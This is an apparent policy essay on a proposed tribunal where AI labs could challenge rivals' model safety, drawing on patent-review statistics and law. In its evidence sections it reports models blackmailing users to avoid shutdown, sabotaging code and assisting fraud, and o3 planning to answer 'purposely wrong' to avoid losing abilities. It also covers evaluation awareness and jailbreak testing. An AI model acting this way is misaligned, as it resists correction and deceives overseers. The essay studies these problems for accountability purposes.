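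But reexamination replaced only some of the challenges that the PTAB lost. The two kinds of PTAB review and reexamination together drew 1,094 filings from January to September 2026, a 27% drop from the same months of 2025 by Unified Patents' calculation. Some of the missing challenges probably moved to court, and others may never have been made. Patent owners seem to have adapted too, filing more lawsuits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade. Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* reports that lawyers consider the new policies a likely reason.

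This makes the recovery in the institution rate hard to interpret. The office may have become more lenient, and the drop in discretionary denials, from 245 in the third quarter of 2025 to 29 a year later, supports that reading. But companies with doubtful petitions may also have stopped filing them, which would have raised the rate even if the office had applied the same rules.

### Can a success rate show that a tribunal is fair?

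A success rate alone is weak evidence of whether a tribunal is fair, because parties adjust to the tribunal. If a tribunal favoured challengers, they would soon notice and bring weaker cases, some of which would lose. Its success rate could end up at the same 60% as a neutral tribunal's. A very high or very low rate is a reason to look more closely, but it could come from biased judges, a strict screen or the parties' choice of cases.

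The rates are more useful when broken down by stage, as the split between discretionary and other denials shows. Readers can then see where a new rule starts turning cases away, but someone would have to read those cases to judge whether they deserved a hearing.

Better evidence comes from having someone else review the same case, which appeals do to some extent. By the end of July 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit had decided 1,634 appeals from PTAB trials, including some under a discontinued procedure for business-method patents. It agreed with the PTAB on every issue in 1,224 (75%), according to Klodowski, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for June and July 2026*. It reversed or set aside the whole decision in 12% and part of it in 10%, and dismissed the rest.

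The rate has been much the same recently. The court agreed with the patent board on every issue in 29 of 38 cases from December 2025 to February 2026 (Rice, Klodowski and colleagues, *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for December 2025*, 2026). It did so in 33 of 42 cases from March to May (Klodowski, Rice and colleagues, *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for March–May 2026*, 2026) and in 18 of 23 in June and July. The total is 80 of 103, or 78%. By comparison, the court upholds about two thirds of the decisions appealed from ordinary federal trial courts (Sterne Kessler, *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals*, 2026).

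The 75% affirmance rate is some evidence that the PTAB's final decisions are sound, but it is weaker than it looks, because losing parties choose which cases to appeal and the court defers to the PTAB on questions of fact. More importantly, the rate covers almost none of the petitions that the office refused to try, because the law largely bars appeals of those refusals. It therefore doesn't show whether the Director was right to deny 407 petitions on discretionary grounds. Appeals are also slow. The median appeal from the patent office took more than 20 months in 2025, on top of the year and a half at the PTAB.

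### What an AI tribunal should publish

The patent record suggests that an AI tribunal should publish the following from its first case:

- Every challenge by filing date, with its outcome added later, so that outsiders can follow all the challenges from one period to the end.
- The reason for each refusal to hold a full hearing, with weak evidence kept separate from discretionary reasons.
- The ruling on each allegation, together with the seriousness of the alleged harm. A challenger that loses on deception but wins on pathogens has achieved more than "one out of two" suggests.
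- Every settlement and withdrawal, and any change the respondent made to the model during the case. In the six months to March 2026 patent owners gave up 633 challenged claims without waiting for a ruling. A lab that adds a filter after receiving a challenge has made its model safer in a way that no count of rulings would record.
- The time from filing to each decision, and whether the respondent was still offering the model when the ruling came.
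- The result of every appeal, and the number of rulings that the losing side could have appealed but did not.
- The number of models that labs released without facing a challenge.

An AI tribunal could also discover some of its own mistakes, because a model it cleared may later cause the harm the challenger predicted. The PTAB has no comparable way to learn which patents were truly obvious. The tribunal should record such incidents, along with serious ones involving models that nobody challenged. It would be harder to identify models that the tribunal wrongly kept off the market, since nobody could observe whether they were harmless in use. A second panel could help by deciding a random sample of cases again, including some that the tribunal had refused to hear, without knowing the first result.

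Only a handful of labs could bring challenges, so percentages would mean little for years. If challengers won three of the first five cases, their success rate would be 60%, but the true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The tribunal should publish the counts and a short account of each case, leaving out dangerous details.

The tribunal will also need to correct its figures openly. Unified Patents publishes its definitions, the date it collected its data and a list of errors in earlier reports. In October 2026 it revised its second-quarter institution rate for patents owned by product-selling companies from 35.6% to 30.2%, after reclassifying some owners. Harness IP's July review still gives the old figure.

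## What exactly would the tribunal decide?

Judges in inter partes review know what question they have to answer because the procedure allows only two grounds for challenging a patent. Before a tribunal could decide whether a rival's released model was "unsafe", the lab bringing the challenge would have to say which harm it feared, how much risk was too much, what it was comparing the model with, and how people would be using it.

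### What the word "unsafe" leaves out

Even labs that worry about catastrophes define them differently. xAI's safety framework (2025) adopted California's legal definition, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A model that helped someone kill 100 people would meet xAI's definition but perhaps not Anthropic's.

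A threshold matters because every model makes mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A user who reports one missed email tells the vendor almost nothing, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data. But an easy way to get any email past the filter is a defect. Other failures are unacceptable even once, and Cattell and colleagues think people have to judge case by case where a failure falls between these extremes.

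The challenger also needs a baseline for judging how much a model's answer adds. xAI's 2025 framework exempted information that is easy to find with an internet search. Anthropic, in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, suggests comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same answer could count as dangerous under one baseline but not the other.

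The result also depends on whether the challenger tests the bare model or the finished product with its filters. Some labs switch off certain filters for vetted customers, such as safety researchers.

What people regard as a safety hazard can also shift with society's views, whereas a security bug is present from the day someone writes the code, as Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building Trust*. The product itself changes even faster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. A tribunal should likewise rule on a named version of a model, with named safeguards, as of a given date.

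### Four claims a tribunal could try

A challenger could make one of four narrower claims:

- The developer broke its own safety framework.
- The model has a dangerous capability above a stated threshold, and the developer has not put in place the safeguards it promised for that level.
- A safeguard fails more often than a stated rate.
- A public statement by the developer about the model's safety is false.

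**Breach of the framework.** A claim that a lab breached its own safety framework is easy to decide if the framework sets a numerical threshold. xAI said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, xAI excused a coding model's MASK result by saying it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The framework had no such exception, so a tribunal could have settled the dispute by reading the framework and xAI's explanation.

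It might not have made anyone safer, though. The same critique calls xAI's limits "near-meaningless", since a model can meet them and still be dangerous. A breach claim also can't cover dangers that the framework leaves out. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy, along with references to cyber operations. A rival that found such a danger in an Anthropic model could hardly call it a breach of that policy. The more a lab promises, the more breach claims its rivals can bring, and they can bring none against a lab that has no framework.

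**A capability without the promised safeguards.** This claim addresses the gravest dangers before anyone is hurt. The challenger has to prove that the model has the capability and that the safeguards are missing, although the developer sometimes concedes the capability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A challenger would therefore have had to prove only that the safeguards fell short.

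Most thresholds are less clear. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. A claim that a model has reached a threshold would also miss harms below it. Anthropic has argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because expensive safeguards or a pause would follow. If a rival could prove that the model had reached the threshold, staying silent would help the lab less, but honest labs would also have a reason to set their thresholds higher.

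**A failure rate above the stated limit** is the clearest of the four claims because both sides can count failures, provided that they agree on the test. xAI's 2025 framework said its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI did not specify whether the queries included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a safeguard. A model could easily stay within the limit without jailbreaks but exceed it when they are included.

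A low failure rate can still leave a lot of danger. If a safeguard fails 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A simple count of failures also gives a vague hint the same weight as complete instructions. And judging labs against their own promises penalises those that promise more. If two labs have identical safeguards that fail 3% of the time, the lab that promised 1% loses and the lab that promised 5% wins. The tribunal could reduce this problem by publishing the measured rate with every ruling, so that customers could compare the safeguards themselves.

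A rival could claim that a lab made **a false public statement** about safety. This claim applies most widely, because labs discuss safety in model documentation, blog posts and interviews, but it is often the hardest to define precisely. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, xAI reports that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode". A tribunal would have to decide what share of refusals counts as "almost all", and which requests to include. xAI measured the rate on its own set of harmful queries, so a rival with harder queries could find a much lower refusal rate without proving the statement false. The claim would not cover dangers that the developer has never mentioned, and labs could best protect themselves from it by publishing less.

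### How much of a safety framework can a tribunal test?

Three of these claims usually depend on what the developer has written in its framework, and the fourth often does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers whose policies include capability thresholds. It identifies only xAI and Magic, a coding company, as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

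xAI has since dropped its numbers. xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June, eight days before the latest version of Anthropic's policy. The table compares the two, with xAI's earlier limits for contrast.

| Framework | Threshold or promise | What a tribunal would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Obtain the queries, run them and count |
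| xAI, December 2025 | The model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK | Run a published benchmark |
| xAI, June 2026 | The remaining risks are "acceptable" | Replace xAI's judgement with its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Filters against chemical and biological misuse are at least as robust as its original ones | Run the same attacks on the old and new filters |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Examine the company's internal work and costs |
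| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Decide how much help is significant |

Under xAI's new framework, the decision to release a model reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", so it would be very hard for a challenger to prove that xAI had followed the required steps but reached the wrong answer. A challenger could still show that xAI had skipped a step, since the company promises to evaluate each model before public release and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year.

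Anthropic's policy gives a tribunal slightly more to work with. It contains a second numerical test for automated research, based on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In Anthropic's example, if developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain, the equivalent of two normal years. The company has revised this threshold more than once in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". For most other dangers, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. It expects to meet that standard for its own models but declines to guarantee that it will.

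Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. Read literally, this wording makes the test depend on what Anthropic has concluded, so a rival could prove that a model had the capability and still lose. The tribunal's rules should say that the tribunal itself decides whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic might not object to this in principle. It acknowledges in the policy that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge which safety arguments are adequate. But judging the strength of an argument takes far more discretion than checking whether a rate exceeds 2%, and a tribunal would probably need a record of decided cases before labs could predict its rulings.

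Developers can also change the standard while a case is running. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework that August, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A sensible rule would be to judge a released model by the version in force on its release date, and an unreleased one by the version in force when the rival began testing.

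That rule would not stop a lab from weakening its promises before the next release. xAI removed its limits when there was no tribunal to enforce them, and a tribunal that enforced only voluntary promises would give every lab a reason to do the same. The frameworks already have "weak teeth", according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. A tribunal could likewise apply a common minimum. If labs set up the tribunal by contract, they could require each member to publish failure limits for the same short list of harms before it may challenge another lab.

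### A panel for disputed reports of flaws

The closest precedent in the AI literature is the panel that Cattell and colleagues propose for contested reports of model flaws. When a software vendor rejects a security researcher's report, the researcher can often do little except publish it and hope for public pressure. The panel would be a neutral body to settle such disputes about AI, especially when only the vendor has the data needed to check the report.

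They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model. The vendor sets out both in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The intent section might promise that a malware detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless files. The scope section lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year. A report then goes through these steps:

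1. The reporter submits one or more inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they conflict with the model card.
2. The vendor checks that the examples support the report.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. It may also ask for more data, or reject the report because the examples are statistically unrepresentative.
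4. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to the independent panel.
5. The panel may ask for the vendor's own data, including secret data that the reporter does not see. If the data do not refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw and the vendor starts work on a fix.

Accepted examples stay on file so that the system can automatically test later versions against them, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

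The proposal also covers uses the vendor did not anticipate. For example, if enough people use a general-purpose chatbot for medical advice, the panel can treat that as a "common use" even though the model card never mentions it. After weighing the harm and consulting the vendor, the panel may recommend a change to the card, a temporary safeguard or a public warning. An AI tribunal could use the same approach to address some dangers that labs leave out of their frameworks.

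The panel has the same weakness as a tribunal that enforces only voluntary promises, because a vendor could escape many reports by stating that its model has no protections. Model cards also have no standard form. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with a card from the French company Mistral that was too sparse for their process. The panel would have to decide how literally to read a promise, too. If a vendor promises that its images will match the demographics of a profession and they miss by a tiny margin, it has technically broken the promise, but the panel might not count this as a flaw if the error is normal for the industry.

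Cattell and colleagues expected vendors and reporters to settle most cases directly, leaving the panel little work. Competitors would probably settle less readily, since the challenger would benefit from a public ruling against a rival. The proposal also relies on vendors to cooperate and gives the panel no way to force a repair. Its designers planned a trial with real vendors and independent adjudicators at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in 2024. Ghosh presented the scheme again that October at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents another system for reporting AI flaws, still found few precedents in software security for problems specific to machine learning.

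### Lab A's challenge to Lab B

A hypothetical case makes the remaining design choices easier to compare. Lab B sells access to a model with a safeguard that should block requests for help with a certain serious harm. In its safety framework, Lab B allows the safeguard to fail in no more than 2% of attempts. Lab A, a competitor, claims the true rate is higher. In 8 of Lab A's 200 attempts, or 4%, the model gave the help that the safeguard should have blocked.

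Lab A is therefore alleging both an excessive failure rate and a breach of Lab B's framework. Lab B could reply that Lab A chose unusually difficult prompts, tested an outdated version, or counted harmless answers as failures. It could also attribute the result to chance, and whether 8 failures in 200 are enough to rule that out depends on the standard of proof. The tribunal would have to decide whether the safeguard fails in more than 2% of the attempts that the framework covers, not whether Lab B's model is safe.

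## What evidence could a rival get, and how would secrets be kept?

A patent challenger works from published documents, but a lab that challenges a rival's model can usually see only how the model behaves in use. The rival does not share its logs, its internal test results, the design of its safeguards or the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

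When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it listed the kinds of evidence behind the company's claims, including capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour, information about its safeguards, and observations of earlier models in use. A competitor with a paid account could run its own capability tests, but it could not see how the model behaves for other customers.

### What a rival can find from outside

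Outside tests are better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API before release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. This helps a challenger, which may need only one clear demonstration, while the respondent will often need internal evidence to rebut it.

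Researchers have already documented serious misbehaviour in models from across the industry. In experiments published in 2025, some models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included Anthropic staff, describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Other claims require access to a lab's internal information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival with only an ordinary user account could hardly have made that case.

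### The cross-evaluation of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025, each using its own internal tests. OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both labs relaxed some of the filters outside their models so that these would not interrupt the tests. OpenAI reported the following:

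| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Replay conversations that human testers had designed to make OpenAI's models break their instructions | Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Ask 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| Invented facts | Ask factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
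| Scheming | Run 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to lie or cheat, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned and rated o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

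OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because it knew its own models better than Anthropic's, had different access to the two labs' models, and had designed the scenarios to be difficult rather than typical. It also checked many of the apparent failures by hand, and so discovered that its automated grader had been unfair to Claude. A lab trying to win a case would have had less reason to make those checks.

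Cooperation ended that August, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports.

In early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement on further tests of each other's models. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of a story in The Information, the proposed terms gave each lab API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both labs would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a summary of other coverage, reports that the labs abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. A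 tribunal would have to change the promise about data, because a challenger that deletes its records cannot prove its case. It could require the challenger to deposit the records with the tribunal and delete its own copy.

### How a rival's test can mislead

A challenger can get almost any failure rate by choosing its prompts. Suppose people trying to get around a safeguard disguise their requests in 20 equally common ways. The safeguard fails 1% of the time against each of 19 disguises and 21% of the time against the last. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but a challenger that uses only the last disguise will report 21%. That figure is accurate and useful, since attackers can also choose the best disguise, but it does not prove that the respondent exceeded a 2% limit on all attempts.

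How a lab summarises its results also matters. OpenAI scored jailbreak resistance on the most harmful tenth of attempts. On such a measure, a model that completely blocks 90% of attempts and gives full help in the rest scores zero. In the scheming test, OpenAI averaged the rates across 13 tasks. A model that cheats in 65 of 100 runs of one task and never in the others averages 5%, the same as a model that cheats in 5% of runs of every task. OpenAI therefore also published the number of tasks in which each model stayed below certain rates.

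Settings and tools can change the result too. In one test, OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor without revealing answers, then tried to persuade them to reveal the answers. Sonnet 4 with step-by-step reasoning switched off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. OpenAI's models did better when the rules also appeared in a "developer message", a channel that Claude did not have. Web access made the test of factual questions almost trivial for the models.

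Automated graders make mistakes that can favour one lab's style. OpenAI asked Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 how a landlord could hide from prospective tenants his prejudice against families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as income and rental history and told the landlord to apply them equally.

The model may also have changed since the test. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the 2025 results.

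A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls evaluation awareness. In one of OpenAI's tests, information available to o3 suggested that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored highly. Its written reasoning contained a plan to get exactly half the questions right and to answer others "purposely wrong". A respondent's clean test results may therefore prove little. A model might also treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and do something it would never do for a customer.

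More realistic tests reduce this problem. The UK AISI built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. A neutral tester could go further with the respondent's help. It could insert test requests into copies of real customer sessions, with personal details removed, and compare the results with those from the challenger's scenario.

### A minimum evidence file

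A challenger should file enough for a stranger to repeat its test. At a minimum, the file should contain:

1. The exact promise or threshold at issue, and the harm that the challenger alleges.
2. The model's name and version, the dates of the test, and the settings, tools and safeguards in use.
3. Every prompt the challenger tried, including those that produced nothing alarming, and how it chose them.
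4. The model's complete answers and any visible reasoning, with the number of times the challenger ran each prompt.
5. The grading rules, and the results of a human check on a random sample of the grades.
6. Results from the same test on the challenger's own model. If both models fail equally often, the test may be too harsh, or both models may be unsafe.
7. A signed statement from an expert on how the answers could contribute to the alleged harm.

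The third item matters most because, without it, a lab that tried 5,000 prompts and filed the 200 most alarming conversations would look the same as a lab that tried only 200. The tribunal could check the total against the respondent's logs.

The respondent should see the whole file, but only after it hands over a copy of the model for testing. If it saw the prompts earlier, it could train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

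### Neutral replication

Neither lab's own test should decide a disputed case. The tribunal could appoint a neutral tester, which would proceed as follows:

1. On the day of filing, the tribunal orders the respondent to preserve the challenged version with its safeguards and the relevant logs. The tester records a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the preserved copy and, if the respondent still sells that version, to the public product. Large differences suggest that the respondent has preserved the wrong thing.
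3. The tester writes down its method and what would count as a failure. Both labs may object before testing starts, but not after they have seen results.
4. The tester repeats a random sample of the challenger's prompts several times each, because a model can answer the same prompt differently.
5. It then runs new prompts, which neither lab has seen, that cover the full range of attempts in the respondent's promise.
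6. Graders score the answers without knowing which lab made the model or which prompts came from the challenger. Two people grade each disputed answer.
7. Both labs may point out errors in the draft report before it goes to the judges.

The repeated prompts would show whether the challenger reported its results accurately, and the new prompts would show whether the weakness extends beyond the challenger's examples. In the dispute between Lab A and Lab B, for instance, the tester might confirm all eight failures and still find a failure rate below 2% on new prompts.

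Replication would cost far less than the labs spend on their models, but it needs people and software. OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly easy to run and thought standard testing software would make future rounds easier. A tribunal should have that software ready before its first case.

### What labs already let outsiders see

In autumn 2026 labs began admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. The evaluators' contracts are the best guide to what outside access labs will accept, although a lab would surely be more cautious with a competitor.

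Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

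On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert their developers' control. The table compares two of the agreements with the conditions that more than 100 researchers and others demanded in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

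| Terms | Access | What the lab may remove from reports | What evaluators may disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether important findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI may also request delays | The conditions and limits of their work |
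| AI Evaluator Forum's demands | Equal to the lab's own highly privileged employees | Only what protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only for a time | Their methods, access and terms |

Both agreements soon proved limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In a safety challenge, one of those developers would be the opposing party.

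The dispute at OpenAI was over access. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke of Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restriction could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. A tribunal should therefore issue a written order listing the systems and records the tester can access, and should settle any disagreement about that order.

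### Four ways to protect secrets

A protective order limits who may see a document and what they may do with it. American courts often let only a party's outside lawyers and experts see a competitor's most sensitive files. Such an order would work for usage logs, but letting the challenger's own researchers see how a rival trains its models would be risky. A researcher who learns that a method works cannot forget it, and the rival would struggle to prove that she had used it.

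The challenger could instead rely on outside experts, who would examine the secret material and give it only their conclusions. Someone on the challenger's side could then question the evidence, which makes this fairer than the flaw panel that Cattell and colleagues propose, where a vendor may give the panel data that the reporter never sees. But few people are qualified, and many already work for several labs. METR, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on working at two labs at once, one idea in the talks that Stan describes, would make experts even harder to find.

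Testing on the respondent's premises keeps the weights inside the building and lets the respondent record every query. It also gives the respondent control over the computers that produce the evidence against it. The digital fingerprint would guard against the respondent substituting another model, and the neutral tester should bring its own prompts and keep its own records.

Sealed findings protect secrets at the end of the case, because the judges read everything but the public gets a shortened ruling. Customers have to trust the tribunal, and other labs learn less about how it will decide the next case. The tribunal should at least identify which conclusions depend on sealed evidence, as METR may do in its reports. The seal should also expire, since a secret about one model loses much of its value once better models replace it.

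The tribunal can combine these methods to suit the claim. If the claim is that a product fails too often, the tester needs the preserved product but not the details of how it was made, so the challenger can see nearly all the evidence. A claim that internal safeguards are missing would require on-site testing and outside experts.

Some respondents will also want secrecy to limit their legal liability. Musk said a lab's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, and Ehsan argues that the written record makes lawyers wary of voluntary testing. A tribunal should not seal a file merely because it would help someone sue. The AI Evaluator Forum's list of interests that justify redaction does not include reputation or legal liability.

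### Copying a model through its answers

A challenger could use a safety test as cover for distillation, the kind of copying Musk expected to show up in the logs. A test adds little to this risk if the model is already on sale. OpenAI's jailbreak test needed about 1,200 prompts per model and its scheming test 1,300 runs, and a competitor could buy that many answers through ordinary accounts. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, or if the tester can see reasoning hidden from customers.

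In those cases, the neutral tester should run the prompts and give the challenger grades and short extracts rather than full answers. If the challenger runs tests itself, the tribunal could limit the number of queries, ban any use of the answers in training, and have someone inspect the logs for requests unrelated to the alleged harm.

The respondent can also abuse its control over access. A lab could cut off a competitor that had begun to find problems with its model. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, though that decision was not about safety testing. Labs that join the tribunal should have to give each other testing accounts and get the tribunal's permission before suspending them.

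### Keeping dangerous details out of print

The evidence in a successful challenge could help others misuse the model, because it contains prompts that defeat a safeguard and may contain the harmful instructions the model gave in reply. In 2025 OpenAI published examples of successful jailbreaks, including one in which o4-mini explained how restaurants fool health inspectors. Publishing that example did little harm, but publishing a prompt that elicits instructions for biological weapons would be far more dangerous.

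Where possible, the tester should use substitute questions that the safeguard is supposed to block but whose answers are harmless. If the test requires questions with harmful answers, those answers should stay on a secure computer, where graders with the right expertise can read them. The judges may need to know only that two of these graders independently found the answers usable as instructions.

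The public ruling could give the type and seriousness of the harm and the failure rate, but not the prompts. Attackers could still use those details to work out where to look, so the tribunal might wait a short, fixed period before publishing to let the respondent repair the safeguard. The tester should then try the repaired version with prompts it has kept back, since the respondent may have blocked only the ones in the file. The tribunal should publish on the set date whether or not the repair works, because otherwise a slow repair would keep the ruling secret indefinitely.

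## Who should have to prove what, and how strongly?

Lab A got past Lab B's safeguard in 8 of 200 attempts, double the 2% limit Lab B set itself. Whether that is enough for Lab A to win depends on which lab has to persuade the tribunal and how sure the tribunal has to be. US patent law puts the burden of proof on the challenger both at the patent office and in court, but the two use different standards of proof.

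### Two standards for one patent

A petitioner challenging a patent at the patent office needs only "a preponderance of the evidence" under the U.S. Code, while a challenger in court needs clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court confirmed the higher standard by eight votes to none in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Microsoft v. i4i Limited Partnership*.

The software company i4i sued Microsoft in 2007, alleging that Word infringed its patent on a way of editing documents. Microsoft argued that i4i had made the patent invalid by selling an earlier program, S4. The patent examiner had never seen S4, so Microsoft wanted the lower standard to apply at least to evidence the patent office had not considered. The trial judge refused, and Microsoft lost.

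Zuhn (2011), in *Supreme Court Holds That Invalidity Must Be Proved by Clear and Convincing Evidence*, sets out the Supreme Court's reasons for requiring this level of proof to invalidate a patent. Congress had declared that a patent "shall be presumed valid", and courts had long required strong proof to overcome that presumption. In 1934 Justice Benjamin Cardozo had demanded more than "a dubious preponderance". Justice Sonia Sotomayor also thought a standard that varied with the evidence would be impractical, because examiners do not have to list everything they consider and often nobody could say whether a document was new to them. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the high standard applies only to questions of fact, not to questions about what the law means.

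The patent office uses the lower standard for all its other decisions on patentability, according to Fish & Richardson. The purpose of the review also supports this standard. In the Supreme Court's *Cuozzo Speed Techs. LLC v. Lee* (2016), Breyer described the review as "a second look" at the office's own earlier decision and said this helps protect the public from patents that cover too much.

### When the office and the courts disagree

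A court can therefore uphold a patent claim that the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB) rejects. If a judge and the PTAB both think there is a 60% chance that a claim is obvious, the judge must uphold it and the PTAB must reject it. Courts had upheld Novartis's patent claims before the PTAB found them obvious, and in 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit sided with the PTAB, according to K&L Gates' *The PTAB Can Offer A Second Chance At Obviousness* (2017). The PTAB had seen different evidence, but the court thought the PTAB could properly have disagreed with the earlier rulings even on the same evidence, as Haynes Boone's *Differing Burdens of Proof in the PTAB and District Courts* explains.

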